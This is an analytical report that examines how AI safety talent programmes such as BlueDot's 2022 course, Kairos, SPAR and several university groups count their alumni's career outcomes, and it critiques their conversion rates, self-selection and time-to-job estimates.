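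The MIT group's size is harder to determine. MIT AI Alignment claims more than 300 active members and 1,300 people on Slack on its home page, while the university's register of student groups lists 127 members. The register may count only people who signed up through the university's website, and the group admits people from outside MIT. Using the register's figure instead of the group's would more than double any retention or placement rate for "members".

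Several people who built the Harvard group now have prominent jobs. Its founder, Xander Davies, joined the founding team of the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and led its work on attacking models' safeguards, according to *Xander Davies* from OATML, the Oxford research group where he is now a doctoral student. Max Nadeau, the deputy director, joined the funder Coefficient Giving in October 2023, according to its *Max Nadeau*. Samuel Marks, who organised the large introductory course of 2022, became a safety researcher at Anthropic.

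These careers are a poor guide to what happened to the 130 people who enrolled in 2022, because all three men ran the programme. Davies told the Crimson that he started the group after his machine learning research had led him to arguments about AI risk. The group may have given him experience and contacts, but it can't have caused the interest that led him to found it.

Counts of research papers have the same weakness. The Harvard group, by then renamed AISST, reported that its members had released over 24 papers and policy works since the start of June (AISST, 2024). Some of these members were postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students who would have been publishing anyway, and the round-up includes one postdoc's three papers on MRI scans. AISST acknowledges that many members arrive "equipped to contribute".

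Both groups also publish lists of organisations where former members work. One person is enough to add an employer, so a list can grow every year even if the share of members who enter the field is falling.

### More applications at effective altruism groups

Outside support can quickly increase the number of people who enter a funnel. In 2024 CEA began giving extra help to the effective altruism groups at ten leading universities, including Harvard, Yale and Oxford. Organisers received mentoring from summer onwards and attended a planning retreat in August. CEA reported that the groups averaged 32 applications each for their introductory fellowships that fall, up from 14 a year earlier.

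This figure doesn't show how many applicants finished or stayed involved, and CEA noted that it was still collecting other data. Two of the groups had received no applications in fall 2023. If the average of 14 includes them, the other eight had averaged 17.5, and part of the increase came from restarting two dormant programmes. By 2026–27, CEA wanted each group to have at least 50 people complete the fellowship and at least eight new people become highly engaged each year. Even with another 32 applications per group in the spring, 78% of all applicants would have had to finish to reach 50 completions per group.

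Later figures from CEA do cover those stages:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended introductory events | 205 | 638 | +211% |
| Completed the fellowship | 113 | 235 | +108% |
| Highly engaged members | 36 | 84 | +133% |

(CEA's own table gives growth of 209% and 233% for the last two rows, apparently because it expressed the new totals as percentages of the old ones.)

The increase therefore extended beyond the top of the funnel. Groups that received only CEA's standard support grew much less, from about 650 to 700 fellowship graduates and from about 200 to 275 highly engaged members. This is some evidence that the extra help worked, although CEA had chosen the pilot groups based on their universities, and groups restarting from nothing had more room to grow.

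These are still yearly totals, and some of the 84 highly engaged members in 2025 may have completed the fellowship in 2024 or earlier. So 84 out of 235 isn't a conversion rate, and neither is Georgia Tech's 15 out of 150. If the pilot still had ten groups, they averaged about 24 graduates each, less than half the target, and just over eight highly engaged members each. The target of eight counted only new highly engaged members.

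## Two years after the course: BlueDot's 2022 alumni

BlueDot later looked up the 342 people it had offered places on its 2022 alignment course, and the Georgia Tech group could do roughly the same for its fellows. BlueDot found 123 of the 342 working on AI safety roughly full-time in early 2024. Only 18 had been doing so when it accepted them.

Dewi Erwan and Jamie Bernardi, who founded BlueDot later that year, ran the course in early 2022 with a curriculum by the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo. They wanted to teach people about alignment, motivate them to work on it and help them find ways to do so, so participants' later careers are a fair test of the course. BlueDot Impact published the results in May 2024 and reposted them a month later on the forum LessWrong as *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024).

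### How BlueDot counted

To get the starting figure, staff read each accepted person's application form, which asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, any experience in AI safety, and career plans. They estimated that 18 were already working in the field.

For the later figure, staff searched LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts for signs of "AI safety-motivated work", and surveyed alumni in January 2024. The search reduces the bias from missing survey replies, but it also means BlueDot looked more widely in 2024 than in 2022. If the same search had found 30 people already in the field at the start, the gain would have been 93 instead of 105.

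BlueDot Impact gives no response rate for the survey and doesn't define AI safety work, so it is unclear whether the total includes doctoral students with a relevant thesis, people on three-month grants or organisers of student groups. It describes the work as "~full-time" but gives no minimum number of hours. Wrongly counting one in 20 of the 324 people who had started outside the field would add 16 to the total. It is just as possible that BlueDot missed people, since some in government or at AI companies say little online about their work. BlueDot could have checked its classifications by having two people classify the same profiles separately and reporting how often they agreed.

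The original title described a rise in the share of BlueDot alumni "having an impact". A reader objected that working on AI safety is not the same as having an impact, and that people can have an impact without a job BlueDot would classify as AI safety work. BlueDot changed the wording to "working on AI safety".

### The conversion rate and its denominator

| | People | Share of offers |
|---|---|---|
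| Applied | 450 | – |
| Offered a place | 342 | 100% |
| Working on AI safety when accepted | 18 | 5% |
| Working on AI safety in early 2024 | 123 | 36% |
| Net gain | 105 | 31% |

BlueDot gives the 2024 share as 37%, but 123 out of 342 is 36%. This may be a mistake, or BlueDot may have divided by a slightly smaller total, since any total from 329 to 336 would give 37%.

If all 18 people who were already in the field stayed, the net gain of 105 means that 32% of the other 324 entered it. If some of the 18 left, more than 105 newcomers must have entered to bring the total to 123, and if all 18 left, the rate would be 38%. BlueDot sorts the 105 by what they wrote in their applications, which suggests that it identified each of them and that all 18 stayed. But it may have identified only the people in the smaller of its two groups and calculated the size of the larger one by subtraction.

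BlueDot had to use offers as the denominator because it did not know who had attended. It had asked facilitators to report attendance on a form after each session, but they mostly didn't. It calls the 123 people "graduates", although some may have attended one session or none. In the previous round (summer 2021), about 120 of 168 participants (71%) attended at least three-quarters of the discussions. If attendance was similar in 2022, nearly 100 of the 342 people missed more than a quarter of the discussions.

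Offers are still a good denominator. People who lose interest in the subject tend to drop out, so a rate based on finishers would exclude many of those least likely to enter the field. For much the same reason, clinical trial researchers count patients who stop taking a drug. But without attendance records, BlueDot couldn't compare people who never turned up with those who came every week. If both groups had entered the field about as often, the course could hardly have been the main cause.

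### Redirected and accelerated careers

BlueDot does not credit the course with all 105 new careers. In their applications, 20 of these people had expressed no interest in an AI safety career, because they either planned to do something else or had done no career planning. BlueDot compared these plans with what the 20 had done since, read their survey answers, and concluded that most of them would not be in the field without the course.

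The other 85 had already wanted to enter the field and had tentative plans to do so. BlueDot claims only that the course accelerated their impact. In survey responses, they described finding suitable roles sooner and being better equipped for them.

The size of the effect therefore depends on what we count as an effect. BlueDot estimated the cost at roughly £440 per student, or about £150,000 for 342 people. The last column divides that total by the number of people in each row.

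| What counts as an effect | People | Share of offers | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working on AI safety in early 2024 | 123 | 36% | £1,200 |
| Entered the field after being accepted | 105 | 31% | £1,400 |
| Entered without having planned to | 20 | 6% | £7,500 |
| "Most" of those 20 | 11 to 19 | 3% to 6% | £7,900 to £13,700 |

The last row is necessary because BlueDot attributes "most of the 20" careers to the course in its main text but all 20 in its conclusion. Even £13,700 is less than a year's pay for a junior researcher, so the course could be good value on the strictest of these definitions. But a funder who used the £1,200 figure to compare the course with other programmes could still be badly misled.

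BlueDot's evidence for the 20 is reasonable but not strong, because it relies on their stated plans, which could have changed anyway. They described those plans in January 2022, ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Bernardi later wrote that the release changed the landscape dramatically, because everyone had now heard of artificial general intelligence. Some people who had expected to work on something else would probably have reconsidered by 2024 without any course, especially if they were already curious enough about alignment to apply for one.

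The case is weaker still for anyone who had not planned a career, because they had no other plan for the course to change, and applying to study alignment for eight weeks was itself a sign of interest. BlueDot doesn't say how many of the 20 were in this group, how many people answered the survey, or how many of the 342 had initially expressed no interest. If that last number was 40, half of them entered the field, which would be remarkable, but if it was 200, only a tenth did.

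BlueDot may have claimed too little credit for the 85. People who want to enter a field and have a tentative plan often don't follow through, and some of these people might have given up without the course. Others may have been less committed than they sounded. After the 2021 round, the organisers suspected that applicants overstate their interest in an AI safety career to improve their chances of a place. If an applicant did this in 2022 and the course then persuaded them, they would be counted among the 85 as someone who had wanted the career all along.

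A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let 𝑝 be the share of the 20 who would have been in the field by early 2024 without the course, and 𝑞 the same share for the 85. The number who were there because of the course is then

20(1 − 𝑝) + 85(1 − 𝑞).

BlueDot's figure of 20 assumes that 𝑝 is 0 and 𝑞 is 1. In the table below, 𝑝 is 25%, which fits "most of the 20", and 𝑞 varies.

| Share of the 85 who would have entered anyway | People in the field because of the course | Share of offers |
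|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 | 4% |
| 90% | 24 | 7% |
| 75% | 36 | 11% |
| 50% | 58 | 17% |

If even a quarter of the 85 needed the course, they outnumber the whole group of 20. So the most important unknown is what would have happened without the course to people who already wanted the career, and BlueDot's survey provides the least evidence about that.

The value of 𝑞 depends on how often people carry out such plans. Suppose that a share 𝑏 of them would enter the field without the course and a larger share 𝑐 enter with it. As long as the course puts nobody off,

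𝑞 = 𝑏/𝑐.

A course that raised the rate from 30% to 40% would have a 𝑞 of 75%. BlueDot could calculate 𝑐 from its own records by dividing the 85 by the number of accepted people who had stated such plans and weren't yet in the field. It would need a comparison group to calculate 𝑏.

Acceleration can also raise the count on a particular date without adding anyone to the field in the long run. Suppose the 85 would all have entered eventually, at a steady pace, and the course brought each of them in six months early. The 85 at work at month 24 would then be the people who would otherwise have entered by month 30. Without the course, 68 of them (24/30 of 85) would have entered by month 24, and the other 17 over the next six months.

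BlueDot doesn't say how much time people saved. If each of the 85 saved six months, which is an invented figure, they would have gained about 42 years of work in total. Twenty extra careers of ten years each would add up to 200 years. BlueDot is therefore right to distinguish between the two groups, even if it can't reliably sort people into them using its application forms.

The course may also have turned some people away from the field. One participant in the 2021 round, who had considered the career on and off for five years, became more certain that it wasn't for them. That can be a good result for the person and may save an employer some trouble. But BlueDot counts the people who moved towards the field without subtracting those who moved away. Someone who had planned to enter in January 2022 and dropped the idea because of the course would just be counted among the 219 people not working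 on AI safety two years later.

### Self-selection

In 2024, Bernardi looked back on the course and wrote that people take a course because they are already interested in its subject, "so you'll never know the counterfactual". He recalled that most participants had read a book or a few blog posts about AI safety before applying.

Several facts about the early rounds suggest that self-selection was unusually strong. According to BlueDot Impact, the team still relied entirely on word of mouth at the start of 2023, so the 2022 applicants would mostly have heard of the course from people or groups already interested in the subject. Bernardi also describes a backlog of people who already believed AI safety mattered but had no structured way to learn about it. One 2021 participant had already intended to leave their job around January 2022 to spend more time on the subject. The course helped them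 plan the move, but a count of alumni would record them as a new entrant whether or not they would have made it without the course.

After the course ended, the 2021 participants estimated that their chance of pursuing a career in AI safety had been 57.5% before it and was now 68%. If the 2022 intake was similar, the average participant already thought they were more likely than not to pursue this career before the course began. A third of them could therefore have entered the field within two years even if the course had no effect.

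The rise of 10.5 points would mean 36 extra careers among 342 people, more than BlueDot's 20. This is a rough guide at best, because only 83 of the 168 participants in 2021 filled in the form, and they had to remember what they had thought two months earlier.

An introductory course also selects people who have not yet entered the field, so the share working in it could rise a lot but could hardly fall. The median age of respondents to the 2021 survey was 24, and many people of that age finish a degree or take a first job within two years. The share of final-year law students who work as lawyers also rises steeply over two years, whether or not they take an extra course. The comparison of 5% with 36% would look impressive for almost any group of young people who had chosen a subject and were about to start work.

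Bernardi is right about any particular alumnus, but a comparison group could still have provided an estimate of the average effect. BlueDot turned down 108 applicants in 2022 and had their application forms, so it could have looked them up as it did the alumni. They would not have been a perfect match, because BlueDot presumably preferred the stronger applicants. But it was also short of facilitators that year, so it probably turned away some good applicants for lack of room.

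Even if BlueDot had chosen the 108 at random, its groups would have been too small to reliably detect an effect of the size it claims for the people it redirected, which is about six points. Suppose that 25% of the 108 had entered the field, compared with 31% of those offered a place. The margin of error on that difference would have been about 9.5 points either way, so chance could easily explain it. BlueDot would have needed about 870 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such an effect.

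"Never" was therefore nearly true for a course of this size, but it no longer is for BlueDot as a whole. BlueDot now trains thousands of people a year and turns many applicants away, so for one year it could choose among borderline applicants by lottery, then look them all up two years later.

Bernardi advised being more specific about a course's aims, for example by counting how many people complete a project that builds towards a career. Those counts are quicker to collect and harder to dispute than counts of people "working on AI safety", but they have the same self-selection problem, since keen people also finish more projects.

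### Growth of the field

The number of AI safety jobs was rising quickly during these two years, so people who wanted one had a better chance of getting it whether or not they had taken a course. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) estimated that the field had about 400 full-time researchers in September 2022, 300 of them technical, and that the number of technical researchers was growing by 28% a year. If the whole field grew at that rate, it had about 330 researchers when the course began and about 550 in January 2024.

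Growth may have been faster than that. An updated count for 2025 found about 1,100 people, which implies growth of 40% a year since 2022 and an increase from about 310 to 615 over the two years of BlueDot's study. But some of this apparent growth comes from the newer count covering more organisations. Both counts are estimates based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work.

On these figures, the field grew by a factor of 1.7 to 2, while the number of people from BlueDot's list who worked in it grew by a factor of nearly seven. This doesn't show that the course outperformed the field, because a growing field needs new staff and people who have just applied to study the subject are an obvious source. The right comparison is with the rate at which equally interested people entered the field without taking the course.

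That rate depends on how many such people there were. Suppose the field filled 250 new posts in the two years. If 2,000 people had been about as interested and qualified as BlueDot's participants, 12.5% of them would have found a post, and BlueDot's 32% would look very good. If there had been only 750 such people, a third of them would have found one, and the course would seem to have made no difference. Nobody has counted these people, though there must have been more than 400, because 450 applied to this one course.

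BlueDot's count, like 80,000 Hours' later one, also looks large compared with the field. A net gain of 105 people would be between a third and a half of the field's growth, and the 123 alumni would make up about a fifth of everyone in it. That is a lot for one round of an eight-week course, even one with little competition. The field took on more newcomers than its net growth shows, because some replaced people who left. But the most likely explanation is that BlueDot used a broader definition of AI safety work than McAleese, who tried to count full-time researchers. Independent researchers, doctoral students and people who run courses could easily be in BlueDot's total but not in his.

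The field's growth and the course overlap as explanations, because some of the people the course brought into the field later founded or staffed organisations that hired others. But where several good candidates compete for one post, a course that helps its alumni win may change who gets the job without making the field larger.

### Later rounds

BlueDot does not appear to have published a comparable follow-up of any other round. In its list of blog posts up to October 2024, the 2022 study is the only one whose title refers to alumni careers. In its report on 2023, BlueDot counted more than 2,000 graduates since 2022 and quoted several who were pleased with the course, but gave no figures for what graduates did next. The 25% conversion rate that BlueDot now advertises measures a different outcome over a much shorter period.

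80,000 Hours' figures for everyone BlueDot had reached imply a rate of 14%, which is the closest figure to an overall rate and well under half the rate for the 2022 course. Later alumni have had less time to find jobs, and "reached" may include people who did much less than a full course. The 2022 intake may also have been exceptional, because the backlog of people waiting for such a course could only be cleared once. BlueDot has since used adverts to reach people with less prior interest. Even if a smaller share of them enter the field, the course could have a larger effect per person, since fewer would have entered it anyway.

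In 2024 BlueDot Impact expected its newer courses to be "even more impactful" than the 2022 one. In 2022 the curriculum was a fixed list of readings with a few open-ended discussion prompts, and staff recruited facilitators at the last minute. Two people spent two weeks assessing applications, and one then spent three months on logistics, which left little time to help the most engaged participants. By 2024 BlueDot had trained facilitators, planned activities for each session and automated most of the administration. These changes should improve the course, but BlueDot has published no career figures to show whether they led more people into the field.

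It could also look up the original 342 people again, now that four years have passed since the course, to see how many of the 123 are still working on AI safety. That matters most for the 20 who had not planned to enter the field, because the value of redirecting a career depends on how long the person stays.

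## Eighty people in full-time roles: Kairos's 2026 retrospective

Kairos, a nonprofit that supports student groups and trains researchers, reports that around 80 people have gone into full-time roles at core AI safety organisations after taking part in its programmes (Kairos, 2026). It published the figure when it announced a two-year, $50 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Kairos mostly used an AI agent to find out what its alumni were doing, whereas BlueDot's staff searched the web themselves for their 2022 alumni.

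### Kairos's programmes and their growth

Kairos started in mid-2024 and runs four main programmes:

- Pathfinder gives the organisers of student groups money and an experienced mentor.
- SPAR pairs aspiring researchers with mentors for part-time, remote projects that last three months.
- The Global Challenges Project holds short residential workshops for students considering careers in AI safety or biosecurity.
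- The Generator Residency supports generalists, who start and run projects instead of doing research.

Pathfinder has grown from 15 organisers a term to over 100, and SPAR is five times as large as when Kairos took it over. Kairos had three staff in January 2026 and 12 by the announcement.

Some of Pathfinder's growth came from taking over support that already existed. In July 2025 Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, passed its funding for AI safety student groups to Kairos. Kairos's *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* told organisers that they would receive about as much funding as before. Many would therefore have had funding without Kairos, though perhaps not a mentor.

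The new grant pays for the next two years, including an incubator and several new teams. The 80 people came through earlier programmes that Kairos had designed to be cheap per participant, so the grant divided by 80, which is $625,000, is not the cost per person.

### How Kairos counted

Kairos describes its method in a footnote:

1. It gathered the records of all its past programmes.
2. An AI agent researched the people in them and picked out those who seemed to have full-time AI safety roles.
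3. Staff checked each of these people by hand. They confirmed the job and judged whether the employer was a "mission-aligned" organisation in AI safety or policy, which Kairos calls a relatively high bar.

Kairos calls its retrospective "shallow" and the resulting estimate conservative. But the estimate covers full-time roles, a narrower outcome than some earlier counts used. Georgia Tech's total of 15, for example, included temporary fellowships.

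Kairos does not publish how many people it searched for, so the 80 can't be converted into an exact placement rate. Kairos's *Head of Groups*, a job advert from September 2026, gives the number of people trained as more than 1,200. If the agent searched for all of them, just under 7% had a qualifying job. But a Kairos advert from autumn 2025 gave the number as over 600, so about half of the 1,200 joined within the past year and had little time to find work. Dividing by the earlier 600 gives 13%, which is too high if any of the newer people are among the 80.

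The records may also predate Kairos. SPAR was already on its fifth round when Kairos took it over in October 2024. The Global Challenges Project also predates Kairos. Seven people named it as an important influence in the funder's 2023 survey, about three years before Kairos adopted it. If Kairos searched those earlier records, the denominator is larger than 1,200, and some of the 80 took part when other people ran the programmes.

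Kairos doesn't split the total by programme either, which limits its use to funders. If 70 of the 80 people came from SPAR, the total would be a good argument for funding more research projects but a poor one for funding more student groups. But Pathfinder's records presumably list organisers and not the members of their groups, so the count would miss a student who joined a supported group, liked the reading and found a job. Producing such people is much of the reason for supporting groups. One organiser in Brazil told Pathfinder that his group probably wouldn't exist without it.

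Two other details could change the total. BlueDot subtracted the 18 people who already worked in the field when it accepted them. Kairos doesn't mention doing this, though it does say that people got their roles "following participation". Kairos also doesn't say whether it counts organisations that recruit and train others as core employers. Jeremy Kintana, for example, directed a student group called WAISI and now works for Kairos, according to the AI Safety Seeding Initiative. Jobs like his are real jobs in the field, but a training organisation that is hiring quickly can raise its placement count by taking on its own participants.

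Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, objects that Kairos raised $50 million on such a shallow study. But the funder may have had other evidence. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a member of the funder's staff cites "massive amounts of evidence", including some of the career histories in that post, for research mentoring, student groups and workshops.

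### Whom an automated search misses

An automated search makes follow-up quicker because staff only have to check the people the agent picks out. If looking someone up by hand takes ten minutes, checking 1,200 people would take 200 hours, while checking 150 likely cases would take 25. With that workload, a small organisation could repeat the search every six months without having to rely on alumni to answer surveys.

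The manual check only corrects one kind of error, though. It removes people whom the agent wrongly picked out, but nobody looks again at the people the agent passed over. These are likely to include:

- people with common names or no public profile
- people in government or security work, whom BlueDot may also have missed
- people who have changed jobs and not yet updated their profiles
- people at large AI companies whose job titles don't mention safety

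Kairos is therefore probably right that 80 is a conservative count of people with such jobs. However, the count may miss more people in some kinds of job than in others. If policy staff are harder to find than researchers, the count will make programmes that train people for policy look worse than they are.

Kairos could estimate how many people with qualifying jobs the agent missed by drawing 100 people at random from those it passed over and looking them up by hand. If the agent had passed over 1,120 people and two of the 100 had qualifying jobs, the best estimate would be about 22 missed, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 79. A sample of 300 would narrow this range a good deal and take only 50 hours.

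The employer test excludes other people by design. It may have excluded doctoral students, independent researchers and founders, depending on how Kairos applied it, and a programme for generalists should produce quite a few founders.

### The case for crediting Kairos

Kairos writes that it was the "primary mediator" of the path into AI safety for a very large fraction of the 80. In a footnote, it acknowledges that it is hard to know what these people would have done otherwise, but it still believes that a large fraction of the outcomes are mostly due to its work, though it gives no number. Its reasons are that it works with people at an early stage, that many of the 80 had no contact with other programmes, and that it surveys participants before and after.

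Working with people early helps the argument, because someone who has barely heard of AI safety was probably not about to take a job in it. But only some of Kairos's participants are that new. SPAR's *Advice for applying* suggests that technical applicants work through the ARENA curriculum and do independent research, and anyone who has done both is already seriously committed. Pathfinder's fellows are organisers, who were usually interested in AI safety before they had a group to run, as the founders of the Harvard group were. Kairos recommends its workshops as the best way it knows to move people "previously introduced" to AI safety into full-time work, so by its own account someone else had introduced them.

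Early contact also leaves more time for other things to influence a person before they take a job. A first course may have started a curious student toward that job, or it may have been one of several influences that year.

The claim that many of the 80 had dealt only with Kairos would be strong evidence if the records were complete. But participants may not list a free online course on their profiles, and neither profiles nor programme records would show the influence of a conversation or a book. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, traces his interest to someone handing him a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university. In the funder's survey, 11% of respondents named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early author on AI risk, among their four most important influences.

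Even if a person's record is complete and lists only Kairos, they may have needed nothing else because the programme was so effective, or because they were so able and determined that they hardly needed a programme. Kairos could look at how far along these people were when they applied. A computer science student with no earlier interest in AI safety would be much better evidence that the programme made the difference than an engineer who had been reading about AI safety for years.

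Kairos has not published the results of its surveys. Before-and-after answers would have the same problems as UBC's career survey. It would be more useful to ask every applicant, before telling them the decision, how likely they think they are to have a full-time AI safety job in a year if they are turned down. If 1,000 participants gave an average of 5%, that would imply about 50 getting such jobs anyway, so 80 placements would suggest a gain of 30. If the average were 8%, 80 placements would suggest no gain. People are often too optimistic in such forecasts, but Kairos could measure by how much by comparing rejected applicants' forecasts with what they went on to do.

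Looking up rejected applicants would now take little work, and SPAR is well suited to it. SPAR tells applicants that there can be little difference between those it accepts and those it rejects, because mentors often have more strong candidates than places and want specific skills. However, the comparison would need to account for applicants' effort. In autumn 2025, SPAR accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. Applying to more projects gives people more chances of being accepted, but those who do so probably also apply for more jobs.

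### Five to nine months

When Kairos began, it estimated that the best people it supported would take one to three years to have an impact. It worried that this was too slow if advanced AI arrived soon, and considered shifting much of its effort away from people early in their careers. It now estimates five to nine months for its most promising participants, which is partly why it is expanding its work with student groups.

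The estimate covers a small part of each intake. Kairos says it is hard to be precise, but this might be the top 10% for SPAR and the top 30% for Pathfinder. In a round of 400 mentees and 100 organisers, that would be about 70 people. Kairos focuses on them because it assumes that a few people produce most of the benefit, which is a reasonable basis for allocating staff time. But if staff decide who is promising partly by watching who finds a job quickly, the group will have found jobs quickly because of how it was chosen. Kairos could avoid this by fixing the list in the first weeks of a programme.

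Kairos also doesn't say which events mark the start and end of the period it measures. Counting from a person's first contact with the subject gives a longer time than counting from their first day at SPAR. Hobbhahn, for example, read his book in 2015, did a master's degree and part of a doctorate to prepare, took part in MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo. That took him about eight years counting from the book, or some months counting from the start of MATS.

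Others in the field also have the impression that people progress quickly. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports seeing many people, including some university students, go from first engagement to useful work in under a year. These observations are some evidence, but they only cover people who have already succeeded.

### Why recent data make people look fast

Suppose half of an intake takes jobs after 6 months and the other half after 36, an average of 21 months. An organiser who checks after 12 months will report an average of 6 months, even if every record is accurate, because the slower half hasn't taken jobs yet.

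This is right truncation, which medical statisticians have studied closely. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* explains it using the example of people who developed COVID-19 symptoms and died by 5 April 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on 20 March could appear in the data only if they died in less than 16 days, so the average time from symptoms to death in these data would be too short.

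The problem affects Kairos strongly because it is young and most of its participants started recently. Kairos says its autumn 2025 round had 309 SPAR mentees and 65 Pathfinder fellows. If the 600 people it had trained by then included that round, only about 230 had started earlier. The table below uses these numbers and assumes, for illustration, that everyone who will take a job does so at an even pace over the three years after starting, which makes the true average time to a job 18 months.

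| Started | People | Months since starting | Eventual placements visible by September 2026 | Average time among those visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before autumn 2025 | 230 | about 18 | 50% | 9 months |
| Autumn 2025 | 370 | about 12 | 33% | 6 months |
| Since then | 600 | about 6 | 17% | 3 months |
| All | 1,200 | – | 28% | 6 months |

Kairos would see an average of about six months, within its range of five to nine months, even though the real average was three times as long. Its estimate may still be right, since its best participants may really be that fast, but a person who took three years could not yet have appeared among those who started with Kairos.

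Because of the same truncation, the count of 80 is lower than the eventual total. In this example, only 28% of placements have happened so far, so the 80 would grow to more than 280 even if Kairos trained no one else.

Waiting a few years wouldn't fully solve the problem if the programmes kept growing. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* lists a separate bias that depends on the phase of an epidemic. While cases are rising, most recent infections are new, so the illnesses and deaths seen on a given day disproportionately follow short delays. The same happens with a growing course. Suppose intakes double every year, roughly SPAR's rate of growth, and half of those placed take 6 months and half take 36. The people taking jobs this month include the fast half of a recent intake and the slow half of one from 30 months earlier,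 which was less than a fifth of the size. About 85% of them will be fast, and their average time will be 10.5 months, compared with 21 for everyone placed from a single intake, however old the programme is.

### Following a whole intake

The remedy is to follow everyone in an intake, as Georgia Tech could do with its fall 2025 fellows, and plot the share who have a job after each month. In the example of the two halves, the line would jump to 50% at month 6, stay flat until month 36, then reach 100%. Someone checking the plot after a year would see that half the intake had no job yet, and would not report an average time.

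Kairos could use these lines to test fairly whether people are finding jobs faster. It could compare the share of the spring 2025 intake who had a job after six months with the same share for the spring 2026 intake. If the 2026 share is higher, either people are moving faster or more of them will eventually enter the field, and only further follow-up can distinguish the two.

Rounds that have run for different lengths of time can also be combined. For each month 𝑖, let 𝑛ᵢ be the number of people who have no job at the start of the month and whose record covers it, and let 𝑑ᵢ be the number of them who take one. The estimated share placed by month 𝑡 is

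1 − (1 − 𝑑₁/𝑛₁)(1 − 𝑑₂/𝑛₂) … (1 − 𝑑ₜ/𝑛ₜ).

The calculation also works with longer periods. Suppose 26 of 400 people in two rounds find a job in their first six months, and only the older round, with 95 people still looking, has a record for the next six. If 6 of those 95 find one, the share placed within a year is 1 − (374/400) × (89/95), or about 12%. People in the newer round count towards the estimate for the first six months, but they aren't treated as having failed to find a job in the next six. The method assumes that people in both rounds find jobs at similar rates, so it is best to draw a separate line for each round first.

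MATS (2026) surveyed alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and found that 70% and 75% of respondents from its two 7th-series cohorts had published something since the programme, compared with 40% and 33% from the next two cohorts. Each cohort had at most 20 respondents, and people chose whether to answer, but the most likely reason for the drop is that papers take time and the later cohorts had had less of it. The drop doesn't show that the programme got worse, just as a young programme's quick placements don't show that placement got faster.

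### Greater urgency

Kairos attributes the change mainly to urgency. It reports that many more people are making risky moves, such as dropping out of university to work on AI safety or leaving well-paid jobs to retrain intensively. Truncation doesn't explain this increase, because staff can see these moves without waiting to learn how long anyone takes to find a job. Six months is also plausible for someone who stops everything else, and Kairos says it sees more fast conversions now than when it started.

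The mix of jobs may have changed as well. In April 2026 Kairos argued that the field's biggest shortage was now generalists rather than researchers. A capable organiser can start running events or hiring staff without years of technical training. If more openings are for generalists, the average time will fall even if aspiring researchers take as long as before.

But leaving a degree to study AI safety full-time is not yet an impact, and some of the people who do it will not find work. An estimate based on fast successes leaves them out. Kairos originally worried about whether support for students would produce results soon enough. The share of an intake doing useful work after one or two years is a better guide to that than the speed of the quickest students. Suppose 5% of an intake finds work within six months. Students are a poor bet on short timelines if almost nobody follows, but a much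 better one if another 15% finds work within two years.

### More applicants in 2026

The top of the funnel has also grown quickly, with SPAR receiving 6,000 applications for its autumn 2026 round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Many applicants mention recent events, including the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Kairos says that more of the applications seem weak, but that the number of good ones has also risen, though more slowly.

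A surge like this lowers some conversion rates even when the programme is doing better. SPAR trained about 400 people in the earlier round and expected to accept well over 500 in the new one, but its acceptance rate would fall from about 17% to 8% or 9%. The rest of the table is invented, based on the assumptions that strong applicants rise from 600 to 900, that 20% of strong participants and 2% of others later find jobs, and that application scores separate the two groups fairly well (by 1.5 standard deviations).

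| | Before the surge | After the surge |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 2,400 | 6,000 |
| Strong applicants | 600 (25%) | 900 (15%) |
| Accepted | 400 (17%) | 500 (8%) |
| Strong people among those accepted | 290 (72%) | 330 (66%) |
| Later jobs | 60 | 70 |
| Jobs as a share of applicants | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Jobs as a share of participants | 15% | 14% |

The programme produces ten more jobs, but the conversion rate from application to job halves. The rate for participants hardly changes because screening removes most of the weaker applicants. It would fall further if screening were less accurate. Kairos is automating parts of its screening in response to the numbers, so the screening is changing at the same time as the applicants. In an open course that accepts nearly everyone, like the German one, a surge of casual interest would directly affect attendance and completion rates.

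SPAR's acceptance rate also depends on how many mentors it can find. Its spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects, about 50% more than the round before, and SPAR says it did not lower its standard for mentors. With more projects, the same applicant has a better chance of a place. The number of applications also varies widely between projects in the same round. In autumn 2025, one project received 249 applications and another received five.

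The surge will make it harder for Kairos to claim credit for later placements. Someone who applied to SPAR because of alarming news about an AI model already had a reason to look for work in the field, and might well have kept looking if SPAR had turned them down.

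## Dividing credit when one person passes through several programmes

Several programmes can truthfully count the same researcher among their successful alumni. Chris Clay, a mathematics student at Bristol, tried to find out how often people take more than one programme. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, he analysed the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former participants in at least one of nine AI safety fellowships.

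### Overlaps among nine fellowships

Clay chose "late-stage" fellowships, meaning those he thought could lead straight to a job. Most of them, including MATS, ERA and the GovAI and IAPS fellowships in AI governance, focus on research, while Talos and Tarbell focus on job placement. He compiled the profiles in summer 2025 and had published his analysis by February 2026, so it doesn't cover the surge of interest later that year. He could find only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, who he estimates are a third to a half of all alumni.

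The table gives his results for five of the nine fellowships and for the whole dataset.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 33 (15%) | 15 (7%) |
| GovAI | 118 | 15 (13%) | 12 (10%) |
| ERA | 84 | 8 (10%) | 17 (20%) |
| Talos | 62 | 11 (18%) | 12 (19%) |
| IAPS | 12 | 4 (33%) | 0 |
| All nine | 647 | 80 (12%) | 72 (11%) |

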